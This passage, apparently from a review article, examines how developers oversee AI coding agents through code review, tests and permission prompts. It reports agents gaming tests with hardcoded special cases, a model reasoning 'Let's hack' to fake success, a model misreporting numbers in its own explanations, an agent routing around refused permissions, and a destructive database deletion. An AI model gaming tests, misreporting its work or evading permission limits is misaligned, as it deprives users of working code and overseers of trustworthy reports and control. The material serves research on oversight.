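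Some projects ask for more detail than a simple "AI" label. PicoClaw has three levels of disclosure: the AI wrote the code and the contributor checked it, the AI wrote a draft that the contributor changed significantly, or the contributor did most of the writing. These levels are probably more useful to a reviewer because they indicate how much a human has already done.

A label such as "Priya used AI to write this" identifies a person who should be able to explain the code and has hopefully read it. With the label "A coding agent wrote this", the reviewer may be the first person to read the code, which could make them more careful. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 15% for a human-written one.

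Naming a person could also make a reviewer less careful, if the reviewer assumes that Priya has already checked everything. Khojah and colleagues' participants disagreed about whether the submitting developer or the reviewer should verify AI-generated code. The code will go unverified if Priya and her reviewer each expect the other to do it.

Naming the AI as author could lead reviewers to take less responsibility for errors, as some managers did when a document came from an "AI employee". But those managers were supervising the AI themselves, while a code reviewer can often hold a human author responsible as well.

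Butler and colleagues suggest that presenting AI as a tool helps explain why they found no penalty. The other experiments don't consistently support that explanation. Gai, Hou and Tu also presented AI as the engineer's tool but did find a penalty, while Singh and colleagues compared human and AI authors and found no supported effect. Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust someone who discloses using AI less than they trust an AI that does the same task alone, because shared authorship makes it unclear who is in control.

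None of these code review experiments compared the two kinds of label. A direct test would show reviewers the same faulty code, labeled as written by a developer, by the same developer using AI, or by an agent, and count the faults they find.

### An agent called a junior developer

Microsoft's engineers gave lower ratings to code with a junior author, so they might also be harder on an agent's code if they think of the agent as a junior developer, as GitHub recommends. This is an inference, because all the juniors in the experiment were supposed to be human.

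Butler and colleagues explain that titles have an effect because people use rank as a clue to ability when they know little else about someone. This applies to a reviewer who is new to an agent, but one who has read its code every day for a year would probably pay little attention to its title.

The experiment also had no authors without a title for comparison. Every author was either a Level 1 or a Principal Engineer, so the results can't show whether reviewers marked juniors down or principals up. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they review senior colleagues' code less thoroughly, which suggests that seniority can earn extra trust. If that is the main effect, calling an agent "junior" would do little, but calling it a "senior engineer" could make its code seem better than it is.

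Even if the lower ratings carried over to agents, reviewers might not catch more errors. The engineers at Microsoft rated the juniors' code as less secure and lower in quality than the principals' code, but left about as many comments on it. A reviewer could rate the Madrid date code "mediocre" instead of "good" because a junior wrote it, and still not notice that it will be wrong in July.

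## Catching defects and shortcuts that pass the tests

Nothing fails when the Madrid date code adds a fixed hour, so a reviewer has to go looking for the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants working with a coding agent fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

### Six tasks with an unreliable agent

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and could all write basic Python, but only seven rated themselves as advanced. Each used an agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up what club members owe.

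Participants had two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for one and a visible failure for one. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get automatic checks to pass before they finished, and the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

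| What the agent wrote | Automatic checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Pass | No defect to find (72 tasks) |
| Silent defect | Pass | Fixed in 28 of 71 tasks |
| Visible failure | Fail, with a comment explaining the problem | "Readily identified", but the paper gives no rate |

The comparison with visible failures is less informative than it seems because participants couldn't finish a task while the checks were failing. The paper also doesn't report how often participants wrongly suspected the correct code, so the 39% is closer to recall than to F1. A participant who distrusted everything would have appeared to oversee the agent well.

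In four more tasks, somebody recognised the silent defect but didn't manage to fix it. Counting those, people detected 45% of the defects.

### Plenty of checking, mostly of the wrong thing

People rarely just accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the compulsory checks, such as running the function again or asking the agent about it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 43 unfixed defects got through:

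| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge is more specific, but it wouldn't reveal the defect either. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, then seeing that the balance was not zero.

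Nine of the 12 people who got the faulty billing code fixed it. Only one in 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one, although people spent longer on that task (8.7 minutes on average, against 6.1). Most people know how a refund should change a bill, but it is easy to overlook the case where one class ends and the next starts at exactly ten o'clock. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and there were only six tasks.

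Results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks, but they were more likely to recognise the defect. Between rounds they had seen how their first three solutions performed, and one said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap". This is about as close as the study comes to a change in participants' beliefs about the agent. Because everyone saw their results, practice could also explain the improvement.

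A visible failure may have made people more alert for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the research on complacency, but the second group contained only six people. The fixes reported for this comparison also add up to one fewer than the paper's total. If the missing fix belonged to the smaller group, the difference would no longer be statistically significant in a simple test.

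### Confident and wrong

In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

Python skill made more difference. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents showed no such link, though a sample of 36 could easily miss a modest one. Delegating hundreds of tasks to agents may teach someone much more about prompting than about where code goes wrong.

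Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they found the defect, but that time included repairing it, so the difference doesn't show that slower review works better. They also rated their checking as more thorough on those tasks, but they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding the defect may have raised them. Eye movements didn't reliably differ between participants who found the defect and those who missed it, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the longer looks at AI-labelled code that Khojah and colleagues measured.

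### Why experienced developers lean on tests

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified the four points at which developers can step in by interviewing 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it and so knew it only on the surface. One of them compared it to other people's handwriting, which is hard to read for much the same reason. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to change a font size. There was also a lot of code, and asking for a correction meant reviewing everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

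They coped by using four rules of thumb:

- If the agent's plan looks good, its work probably follows the plan.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look over the code or the agent's summary will show up any problem.
- In unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Under the last rule, developers trust the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit" to them.

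Not everyone worked like this all the time. One developer approved every line of serious software, and another reviewed some agent code more strictly than human-written code. Several were less strict with prototypes, which seems sensible. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the rules as necessary adaptations to an impossible volume of work rather than laziness.

One interviewee argued that nobody needs to read the code if humans take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the designer wants. The second condition is hard to meet because designers may overlook the same cases when writing tests as when instructing the agent. For example, a designer who doesn't think to tell the agent about daylight saving is unlikely to think of testing a July order.

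A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* followed the same rule with less experience to justify it: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The researchers had told the participant beforehand that the checks were incomplete.

### Approving code without fully understanding it

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The results suggest that partial understanding is now normal (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if human review looks inadequate.

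Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that the code runs and passes tests. Yet 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, which suggests that many review code without fully understanding it.

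Other answers point to gaps in that review. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. About 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable for the result. In a survey scenario where one agent wrote the code, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it, 48% said the person who requested the change was accountable, and 14% said the person who approved it was.

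The 26% may overstate understanding, given how confident people were about defects they had missed. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* offers an explanation. Developers who write code by hand usually get stuck if they don't understand the problem, which alerts them to the gap. When they review an agent's change that already passes its checks, they get no such warning and can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Developers have always pasted in code they only half understood, but an agent lets them do so with whole features.

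### A special case that passes

A shortcut can defeat the rule that passing tests mean correct code in very few lines. Here is a test for the Madrid sales program, followed by a function that passes it:

```python
from datetime import datetime

def test_order_after_midnight():
    # 23:30 UTC on 31 January is 00:30 on 1 February in Madrid
    assert sales_month(datetime(2026, 1, 31, 23, 30)) == 2

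def sales_month(order_time):
    if order_time == datetime(2026, 1, 31, 23, 30):
        return 2
    return order_time.month
```

The function should return the month in which an order was placed, in Madrid time. It returns 2, for February, if the order was placed at the exact moment used in the test. For every other order, it still returns the UTC month, which was the original bug.

Comparing this with the honest error, the fixed hour, shows how little the test can distinguish:

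| Order time (UTC) | Correct month | Fixed hour | Special case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January, 23:30 (the test) | February | February | February |
| 28 February, 23:30 | March | March | February |
| 30 June, 22:30 | July | June | June |

All three versions give the same result for the one order that the test covers. The special case is worse code than the fixed hour because it fixes nothing, but it is much easier to spot. Anyone who opens the file will wonder why a sales report needs a rule about a single minute, whereas the fixed hour looks like a reasonable conversion.

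Reading the code is a good defence against special cases written to pass the tests, but it can't reveal a harmful command that left no trace in the files. *SpecBench* reports that on another benchmark, EvilGenie, language models judging the code detected reward hacking better than extra hidden tests did.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, reproduces some of the reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one passage, which ends "Let's hack," a model kept running out of time on a task. It worked out that the tests only called the main program and checked the result, and it planned to report success whenever the input was empty.

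### Whether to treat the agent as purposeful

Thinking of a coding agent as someone trying to get away with something might help a reviewer. Training rewards coding agents for passing tests, so an agent that gets stuck may do whatever makes them pass. A reviewer who expects this will look for conditions that check for the test's exact values, tests that the agent edited or deleted, and code that returns an answer before doing any work. A reviewer who thinks of the agent as a calculator may look only for accidental mistakes.

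Wilson (2026), the technology editor of the security podcast Risky Business, comes close to this view in *What I learned from cheating clankers*. He says that understanding how agents game tests has changed how he interacts with his own agents. MIRI also describes the behaviour in purposeful terms, as attempts to cheat. Neither measured whether people who think this way catch more of it.

The opposite view is that human motives are a poor guide to a system that doesn't have them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models in an environment with the answers removed. Nearly all of them searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after a legitimate attempt had stalled. Gui argues that they learned to do this in training environments that leaked the answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. *Deconstruct* (2026) objects to purposeful language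 more generally. It argues, for instance, that a model that copied its files after being told of a shutdown was repeating a pattern from training and did not care about deletion.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave more practical reasons to doubt the comparison between agents and people. An agent might make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and decide the opposite elsewhere in the project, or it might refer to parts of the program that don't exist. A person who did this would seem either very confused or dishonest, and a reviewer who expects the agent to cheat cleverly will not be looking for signs of confusion.

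People who cheat also tend to hide the evidence, but an agent may take a shortcut without putting any trick in the code. *Why do models task game* describes a test in which an agent has to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds and keep it looking right. The automatic checks on the pull request cover neither requirement, so the agent can mark the work ready for review before it meets both. A reviewer who searched the code for special cases would find nothing.

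The two sides disagree more about how to describe the agent's behavior than about how to respond to it. A reviewer can expect an agent to aim at passing the tests without holding any view about its motives, and Gui's account of training supports that expectation. It also gives reviewers reason to be most suspicious on hard tasks. The risk comes from assuming that the agent has other human traits too. A reviewer who has ruled out cheating may relax and miss a problem like the fixed hour, which involves no cheating.

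The experiments described so far don't settle the question. Wiles, Khojah, Dissanayake and their respective colleagues all planted ordinary errors instead of shortcuts, and none of them varied whether people saw the AI as pursuing a goal. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose video explaining how language models work made people less likely to go along with contradictory answers. That result slightly favours the mechanical view, but the AI in that experiment wasn't taking shortcuts.

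### How often leading agents take shortcuts

How much any of this matters depends on how common shortcuts are. The rates have fallen quickly for the newest models, although the evaluations measure rather different things:

- **Impossible coding problems.** These can be "solved" only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives the rates for that model and an older one.
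- **Goodhart Labs' benchmark.** It consists largely of honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting way to cheat. The results appear in a post from November 2026 by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.
- **OpenAI's honeypot.** This test measures whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the results.

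| Evaluation | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| Goodhart Labs' benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 30% |
| Goodhart Labs' benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 10% |
| OpenAI's honeypot | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48.2% |
| OpenAI's honeypot | GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% |

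GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest cheating rate METR has recorded for a publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

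These rates don't measure how many ordinary pull requests contain a shortcut. The evaluators built most of the tasks to invite cheating, whereas an agent can solve many of the problems in a developer's normal work without cheating. Instructions also affect the rate. Telling Claude Mythos Preview not to hack the impossible problems cut its hacking rate from 37.5% to 20%.

Low rates of shortcut-taking may depend partly on the model knowing that it is being tested. On one honeypot, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark. A company's code repository has no such notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of failures in its test results does not establish reliability across settings.

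The amount of cheating found also depends on how closely someone looks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. One earlier audit found it in 0.3% of logs, and another in 3.4% of successful runs. Different models and tasks probably explain some of the gap, but it is very large.

Developers who review code by reading the agent's account of it can be misled, as peralice, who studies cheating for a living, nearly was. While skimming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice found Fable 5.2's explanations so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did.

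### Why rarer shortcuts are harder to catch

It is better overall for agents to take fewer shortcuts, but each remaining shortcut becomes harder to catch. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers throughout, that a developer reviews 1,000 pull requests from an older agent that takes shortcuts in 20% of them, and 1,000 from a newer agent that does so in 1%. She catches 80% of the shortcuts from either agent and wrongly suspects 5% of clean changes.

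| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a shortcut | 200 | 10 |
| Shortcuts she catches | 160 | 8 |
| Clean changes she wrongly suspects | 40 | About 50 |
| Share of her suspicions that are right | 80% | 14% |

Her skill is the same in both columns, but with the newer agent about six in seven of her suspicions are false alarms. Each false alarm takes time and perhaps an awkward conversation with whoever requested the change. She will reasonably start to think that odd-looking code from this agent is usually fine. The shortcuts she misses won't correct that impression, because they pass the tests and she won't hear about them at least until the July sales report comes out.

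Suppose her attention slips as a result and she catches only 30% of the newer agent's shortcuts. She now misses seven instead of two. She missed 40 with the older agent, so the shop is still better off unless the average missed shortcut has become nearly six times as harmful. This could happen if the remaining shortcuts are mostly in the hardest work, as Gui's results suggest they might be, and if defects there also do the shop the most harm.

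## Approving the commands an agent wants to run

Action approval lets a developer stop a harmful command before it runs. An agent's command can delete a database or copy a password to another machine without changing a line of code, so the developer may not be able to find the problem in the code later, as they could with a shortcut they missed in a pull request. Approving a command also requires predicting what it will do, usually in the middle of something else, while a pull request reviewer reads finished work and can come back to it.

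### A deleted database and nothing to review

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes what went wrong on 26 February 2026, when he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent was working with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file.

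1. Grigorev had a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and started building everything again.
2. He noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources, questioned the agent and cancelled the command. Some duplicates already existed by then.
3. The agent began deleting the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive from his old computer and pointed the agent to it.
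4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of another project, an online course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent said it would run `terraform destroy`, since deleting the resources through Terraform would be cleaner. He thought this "looked logical" and let it go ahead.

The command deleted the course platform's database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

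A reviewer who read only the code would have missed the danger, since the website's code and the Terraform description could both have been perfect. The danger came from the state file on the disk when the command ran, which a pull request for the website would not normally show. Reading the command closely wouldn't have helped much either, because `terraform destroy` is the same command whether the file lists a few duplicates or a business's entire infrastructure. Grigorev needed to check the list of what Terraform was about to delete. He now reviews every plan himself and runs the commands by hand.

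He calls the incident his own fault. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. Where the outcome was clear, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. People are more likely to post about disasters than near misses, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage.

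### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt pauses the agent until the developer allows or refuses an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a single line with the raw command, and that this kind of prompt carries the least information.

Zhong and colleagues give an example of how little a developer can learn from an approval prompt. An agent asks to run an ordinary build command in a project that depends on a malicious package. The package's build script reads the developer's private login key and changes their settings, but the prompt looks the same as it would for a harmless build.

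Developers can avoid answering every prompt by telling the agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command, or by turning on automatic approval, which lets it run everything without asking. They can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to the rest of the machine.

Many Claude Code users have taken one of the first two routes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. About half of users of the command-line version have written a rule that allows some commands automatically. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which in practice means almost any action.

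### Clicking through

People who repeatedly see the same warning tend to stop reading it, an effect called habituation. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This difference may be a sign of habituation, but careful users would also approve most prompts, because most commands are harmless, and might reject a plan just because it is clumsy.

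Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that permission prompts were the point. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to the automatic check that now replaces most prompts in Claude Code:

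| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By then, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than ordinary users are to refuse a command of any kind.

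The 13.6% rate may not hold generally. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify changing the default. The testers weren't risking their own projects, which probably made them less careful. The company also doesn't report how many safe commands they refused, or whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the rate is so low that real developers could catch dangerous commands several times as often and still miss half of them.

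The automatic check has weaknesses too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Grigorev had asked for the duplicates to be deleted, so the check might have made the same mistake in his case. Anthropic says that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully.

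Developers describe their own behavior more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of those surveyed answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were all so similar.

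Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may only show that someone is tired or in a hurry. They describe an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When participants could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask for approval, but a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

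Habituation can affect code review too. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 241 reviewers of pull requests from Copilot's agent raised their approval rate by an average of 9.1 percentage points over time. Improvements in the agent's code could justify some of that increase, but the paper's analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments supports habituation as the explanation.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

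*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that the developers who review code most carefully also take the most care over commands. In August and September 2026, the researchers surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them daily. They asked how carefully each person reviewed generated code, and how often they approved seven types of action without close review.

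The types included:

- reading passwords or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or proprietary data
- changing production, database or deployment settings
- running destructive or privileged commands
- using the internet, external services or connected tools

The share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for sensitive files to 36% for the internet and external services. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type:

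| Group | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Other developers | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Aware of a security or privacy incident, or a concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Not aware of any | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The 61% sounds worse than it is because it includes anyone who approves at least one of seven types of action without close review, even someone who does so for web searches but studies every deletion. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action this way can be reasonable. The 21% for sensitive files is more worrying, because a mistake there can be impossible to undo.

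The comparison between careful reviewers and other developers is also imprecise, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.42. If the true rate for other developers is 67%, the rate for careful reviewers could be from about 45% to 74%. The survey shows that many careful reviewers are relaxed about commands, but it can't rule out that they are noticeably stricter than other developers.

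Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and reading sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Some people may also be more inclined to check things before agreeing to them.

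Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more without close review. The survey asked how independently agents worked on 11 kinds of task, and the link appeared in 48 of the 77 combinations of task and action type, with modest correlations between 0.16 and 0.43. Wu and colleagues found no sign in any of 110 comparisons that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with other protections, such as restricting what the agent can access.

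The link may be partly true by definition, because part of letting an agent work independently is not looking closely at what it asks to do. But autonomy in documentation and research showed no link with approval, which suggests that the two questions measured different things.

Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between tasks explained 2%. Beliefs about agents could account for some of the differences between developers, but so could experience, patience and employers' rules.

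### Why knowing about incidents doesn't seem to help

Surprisingly, developers in the survey who knew of an incident or a concerning practice were more likely to approve actions without close review than developers who knew of neither (70% vs. 43%; odds ratio 3.02, 95% interval 1.46 to 6.38).

Heavy use could explain the association if heavy users both hear about more incidents and get more tired of prompts. But when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited, the odds ratio only fell to 2.76 (1.32 to 5.78). This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the survey didn't count prompts. Among daily users, a developer who runs several agents all day might face a hundred times as many prompts as one who asks for one small fix.

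The causation could also be reversed, since someone who approves everything is more likely to have an incident of their own to report.

Alternatively, what people learned may not have been relevant to approving commands. One of the survey's examples of a concerning practice was generated code with passwords written into it. A developer who knows about that has a reason to read the code more carefully, but not necessarily the commands.

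The answers could also reflect candour, since people willing to admit they saw something worrying may also be more willing to admit to careless approval. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 12 people who gave the same answer for every action type, and the result held. This check accounts for the laziest respondents but not for differences in honesty.

The 65 developers working on safety-critical systems were also looser than others about approving six of the seven action types. Perhaps they work in more restricted environments, where any one command can do less harm; otherwise, the result is alarming.

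This doesn't mean that stories about incidents make people careless. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Also, only 46 people in Wu's survey knew of no incidents, so the size of the gap is uncertain even if its direction is right.

Another explanation, from Wu and colleagues, is that developers who know the risks have moved their attention from approving actions to watching the agent. In their survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

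### Interrupting instead of approving

The best evidence for that shift comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

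Anthropic argues that experienced users supervise differently. If they had just stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen. Suppose a new user fixing the Madrid sales program approves 30 commands one by one and refuses the 31st because it would edit the wrong file. An experienced user lets the agent run, sees it open the wrong file and stops it. Both users step in once, at about the same moment, but the experienced user also avoids 30 prompts of the kind that people learn to approve without reading.

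The same example shows why the figures can't prove that experienced users are equally careful. With automatic approval on, there are no prompts to refuse. Interrupting is then the only way to step in, so interruptions would rise even if people stepped in less often overall. The figures also compare users at different levels of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

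Anthropic lists five reasons for interrupting an agent, which cover about two thirds of interruptions. The most common were that the agent needed missing context or corrections (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous command wasn't among the five. In Wu's survey, a third of developers said they intervene when an agent is about to run a risky or destructive command, but twice as many said they intervene because it has misunderstood the task.

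Interrupting an agent seems a good way to keep it on course, but a much less reliable way to prevent sudden damage. Grigorev, for example, was watching and stopped the first mistake while Terraform was still building duplicates. He was also watching when the agent announced `terraform destroy`, but he didn't realize anything was wrong until the course platform went down.

### Where beliefs might come in

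Wu and colleagues didn't ask developers what they think an agent is, and neither Anthropic's experiment nor its session data measured beliefs. Beliefs could affect approval in at least two ways, but both are hypotheses.

The first possible explanation is that developers who think of an agent as a code generator see the code as its product and the commands as incidental, so they don't think of its actions as something to review. This would explain how someone can read every line of a pull request but approve the commands behind it without checking them. It fits less well with the finding about diffs, since people who inspect code changes line by line were stricter about several types of action.

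The second is that developers who think of an agent as a colleague give it a colleague's access. A company gives an experienced engineer access to the live database partly because she knows which database is live. An agent on a developer's machine often has the developer's own access from the start, whether or not it can tell which database is live. The comparison could also make people more careful. Few companies would let a junior developer delete production systems in their first week, so a developer who thinks of the agent as a junior colleague might restrict it more.

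Developers who think of an agent as a colleague could also misjudge what a refusal means to it. A colleague who is told not to open the password file will understand that they shouldn't get the passwords some other way, but an agent may try to work around the refusal. After one of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports involving a similar loophole, in which restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools did not apply to shell commands that could do the same thing.

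Developers' beliefs about an agent may also matter less than the environment it runs in. In Salerno's survey, 57% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, but 82% said the same about working in a controlled or isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, the most common answer was reliability, though more than half of the responses also included a request for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A developer who approves a deletion without reading it may do so because they trust the agent or because they have a backup.

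## Whether developers act on their beliefs, and how experience changes both

A developer who thinks of an agent as a junior engineer has an obvious reason to review its work. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then, in the same session, watched 14 of them code with an agent, so they could compare what the engineers said about reviewing an agent's work with what they did.

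In the interviews, the engineers often described the AI as a junior colleague, as experienced developers elsewhere do. One said he trusted it "but not 100%". Engineers with this view were more likely to describe reviewing its output carefully and less likely to say they accepted suggestions wholesale.

### Careful in the interview, less so at the keyboard

Each engineer then chose a task and worked on it with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The options were writing code that lets users update their profiles, setting up a new project, and fixing a bug that put uploaded files in the wrong person's folder. The instructions never mentioned security, but each task had security implications.

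None of the 14 asked for security in their first prompt. (One passage in the paper says 12 of the 14, but the main results say none.) Only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the profile code took the user's ID from the request itself, so anyone could edit another user's profile by sending a different ID. The other finished his bug fix, asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned of one he hadn't considered.

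Leaving security out of a prompt is consistent with the junior-engineer view, since someone who plans to review a junior's code may see no need to list every requirement first. But only two people caught an unstated problem afterwards, which is harder to explain. The engineer who trusted the AI "but not 100%" said that he reads its code before running it and always validates user input. He chose the profile task, where that habit mattered most, but didn't catch an unstated problem. Feeling responsible apparently wasn't enough for another engineer, who said that insecure code is "on me" and attempted all three tasks but didn't catch one either.

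Those are only two people, and the agent may not have written the same flaws for everyone. Bappy and colleagues also don't compare how many problems engineers caught when they held the junior-engineer view and when they didn't. They report that experience didn't predict who succeeded, and that the person who spotted the profile flaw had worked for only about a year and a half. But with two successes in 14 sessions, the study could hardly have detected a link with experience.

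### What the gap means for interview studies

Interviews and surveys usually ask the same person what they believe about an agent and how they check its output. People can make these answers consistent without changing how they work. A developer who compares an agent to a junior developer will naturally say they review its code, because people review juniors' code. A link between belief and *reported* checking may therefore show only that developers understand the comparison.

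Several findings about developers' beliefs are weaker because the researchers didn't observe whether developers acted on them. For example, Zakharov and colleagues' interviewees who saw AI as a tool set stricter standards for it, but the researchers didn't watch whether they applied those standards.

Developers can give a misleading picture of their habits without lying, because they may have their most serious work in mind when they answer. Watching them code is not a perfect test either, since nothing bad happens if they get a study task wrong. One engineer in Bappy's study was satisfied with the agent's output there but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". However, these engineers had just spent about half an hour discussing security with a researcher, which should have made them unusually likely to think about security during the task.

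Interviews are more convincing when people admit to unflattering habits, since few would invent them to impress a researcher. One engineer in Bappy's study said "I become lazy with AI tools", and several of Dhanorkar's interviewees described treating passing tests as proof that code is correct.

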